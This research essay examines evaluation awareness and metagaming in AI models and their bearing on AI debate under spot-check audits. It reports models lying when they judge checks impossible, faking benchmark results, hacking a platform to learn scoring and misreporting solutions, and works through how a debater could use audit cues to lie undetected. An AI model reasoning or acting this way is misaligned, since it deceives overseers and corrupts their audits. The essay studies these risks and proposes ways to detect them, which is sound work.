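In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions' outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

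The system card also estimates how often awareness of being tested affected what the model did. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated safety tests, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

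Awareness of being tested could have made the model's choices better or worse, and, as cheema points out, the card includes little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The figures therefore don't show that the model behaved well in 43% of transcripts only because it recognised a test, which would be worrying. The judge may also have wrongly attributed some choices to awareness, given how badly such tools did with Donnelly and colleagues' model.

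Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the report also warns that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that models can't exploit gaps in it. The second possibility is more serious for debate, because a debater can know that it is in training without knowing which of its claims an auditor will check.

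### Reasoning about what a grader can see

Apollo Research and OpenAI have studied this broader kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term for any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that falls outside the task's scenario. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and its guesses about the grader may be wrong.

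Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from a phase of reinforcement learning that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training. In tests of whether it would misbehave, the share of responses in which it mentioned this kind of test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no tasks of that kind. Such remarks stayed at zero in tests of engineering ability, but metagaming in general increased in both kinds of test. Metagaming also became more common in one scenario where the reasoning stayed the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase.

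In one scenario, a model answers a private survey that will affect which powers it receives. A safety board then asks for a copy and will refuse the powers if the answers look too power-seeking. In its reasoning, o3 concluded that "they can't check. So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. An audit-aware debater would similarly consider whether an unpublished trial might be checked. The example comes from a late training checkpoint, and OpenAI published it as an illustration, so it can't show how often a model reasons this way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

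More metagaming didn't consistently mean more or less misbehaviour. In the survey scenario, o3 reasoned about oversight increasingly often during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The effects of later safety training also varied by test. In a test that invited the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Metagaming hardly changed in an impossible coding task. In a test of deliberate underperformance, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model in the log test had stopped reasoning about the grader or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

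Models occasionally reason this way in real use too. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model had detected that it was in real use.

### Changing what the model believes

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's comparisons over time can't separate the effect of a model's belief from the effects of everything else that training changed. To isolate that effect, researchers have to change the belief while keeping the task the same.

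The simplest way for a model to learn that it is being tested is to be told. A coding agent running on Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt included the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These figures come from a few days' work that peralice (2026) calls very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Like Ghosh's monitoring notices, the line may work partly by reminding the model how it should behave.

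The same tests contain a hint of displacement. Across a wider set of environments with tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next most honest model. In some of the attempts that the grader marked as cheating, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming numbers that differed from those in its code. These attempts had looked like grader mistakes on first reading. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test about as readily as Opus 5.5. The obvious traps therefore made it look more honest than it was, much as a debater might tell the truth only on claims that plainly invite a check.

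Another method is to edit the model's reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested makes covert misbehaviour more common and inserting them makes it less common, according to Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. But Donnelly and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

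Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, with limited effects on other behaviour, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it might use suspicion of a test as one way of recognising a harmful request, in which case a real harmful request would raise the same suspicion. Suppression in the later Mythos Preview again increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card. Anthropic reported that the effect on deception and important omissions, the behaviours that matter most in a debater, was slightly larger in Opus 4.7 than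 in earlier models but still modest overall.

Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers instead of finding them. A debater with web access that recognised an audit might likewise look for a copy of the auditor's database.

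These experiments show that a belief about testing can change what some models do, sometimes by a lot. The effect depends on the model and the task, and it can go in either direction. None of the experiments rewarded models for lying when they thought nobody would check, as training by debate might. They therefore show what current models do by default, and a debater could learn to use the same signals much more.

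### What a cue is worth

Suppose an auditor examines 10% of episodes and checks every claim in them, always exposing a false one. Some feature of the question, perhaps an exam-like phrasing, appears in 80% of audited episodes and 20% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an episode without the feature is audited:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2+0.9\times 0.8}=\frac{0.02}{0.74}\approx 2.7\%.$$

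An episode with the feature has about a 31% chance of being audited. When the feature is missing, the expected penalty for a lie falls to about a quarter of its average level. Suppose a lie adds 0.2 to the debater's reward and the penalty for a caught lie is 4. At the average audit rate of 10%, the expected penalty is 0.4, twice the gain. In episodes without the feature, it is only 0.11, so lying raises the debater's expected reward. The auditor would need a penalty above 7.4 to deter lies in those episodes, whereas a penalty just above 2 would have been enough if the debater had no such cue.

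Training could teach a debater to respond to this difference without any calculation. A yes-or-no cue of this strength has an AUROC of 0.80, within the range Li and colleagues measured for telling tests from real use. So if audited episodes differed from the rest as much as their test transcripts differed from real conversations, current models could probably find a cue this strong.

Such a cue also makes the audit record misleading. The table shows the case where the debater lies in every episode without the cue and in no others, and the audit rate is again 10%.

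| Cue appears in audited / other episodes | Chance of audit without the cue | Audited episodes with lies | All episodes with lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% / 40% | 6.9% | 40% | 58% |
| 80% / 20% | 2.7% | 20% | 74% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 82% |

As the cue improves, the debater lies in more episodes, but the auditor finds lies in a smaller share of audits. With an 80/20 cue, the auditor would find lies in one audited episode in five, although almost three in four episodes overall contain them. More audits wouldn't correct this estimate, because the additional episodes would come from the same unrepresentative group.

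### Cues that random selection can't remove

Tests differ from real use because different people write them for different purposes, but audited and unaudited debates don't have to differ at all. If the auditor draws its sample at random after the debates are over, every feature is equally likely to appear in audited and unaudited debates, as in the table's first row. Even if the debater is excellent at recognising tests, each debate still has a 10% chance of an audit, so the evidence on evaluation awareness doesn't carry over to this kind of spot-check.

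It does carry over when the auditor can't sample freely, for example when the auditor has private answers on only some subjects. A developer can look for cues in the selection by training a separate classifier to predict from a finished transcript whether the auditor selected it. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new debates would reveal a cue. The main weakness of asking the debater directly is that it may not answer honestly. The classifier test avoids this problem, but a weak classifier could miss a cue that the debater has found.

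Recognition also matters after deployment. If the developer audits debates only during training, any difference between real requests and training questions becomes a sign that no check will follow. Even if the debater is no longer being trained, it might already have learned to lie whenever a check seemed unlikely. If the developer kept auditing a random share of real debates and training the debater on the results, that training would penalize the habit. Without further training, the audits could still reveal the lies.

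Even when auditors choose episodes perfectly at random, a debater may be able to tell from the content of its own claims which ones they could check. In the drug debate, a debater with this ability could be certain of an audit and still have no reason to avoid inventing an interim result that the auditors couldn't check.

The measures of evaluation awareness all assess whether a model can tell that an exchange is a test, but a debater choosing where to lie needs to know whether anybody could settle a particular claim. The reasoning in o3's survey scenario suggests that at least one model considered this without being prompted to. Researchers could measure the ability by giving models a list of claims and a description of the auditor's sources, asking which claims the auditor could settle, and comparing the answers with what auditors actually settle. Current models would probably do well,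 since the task requires little more than knowing what kinds of evidence people publish.
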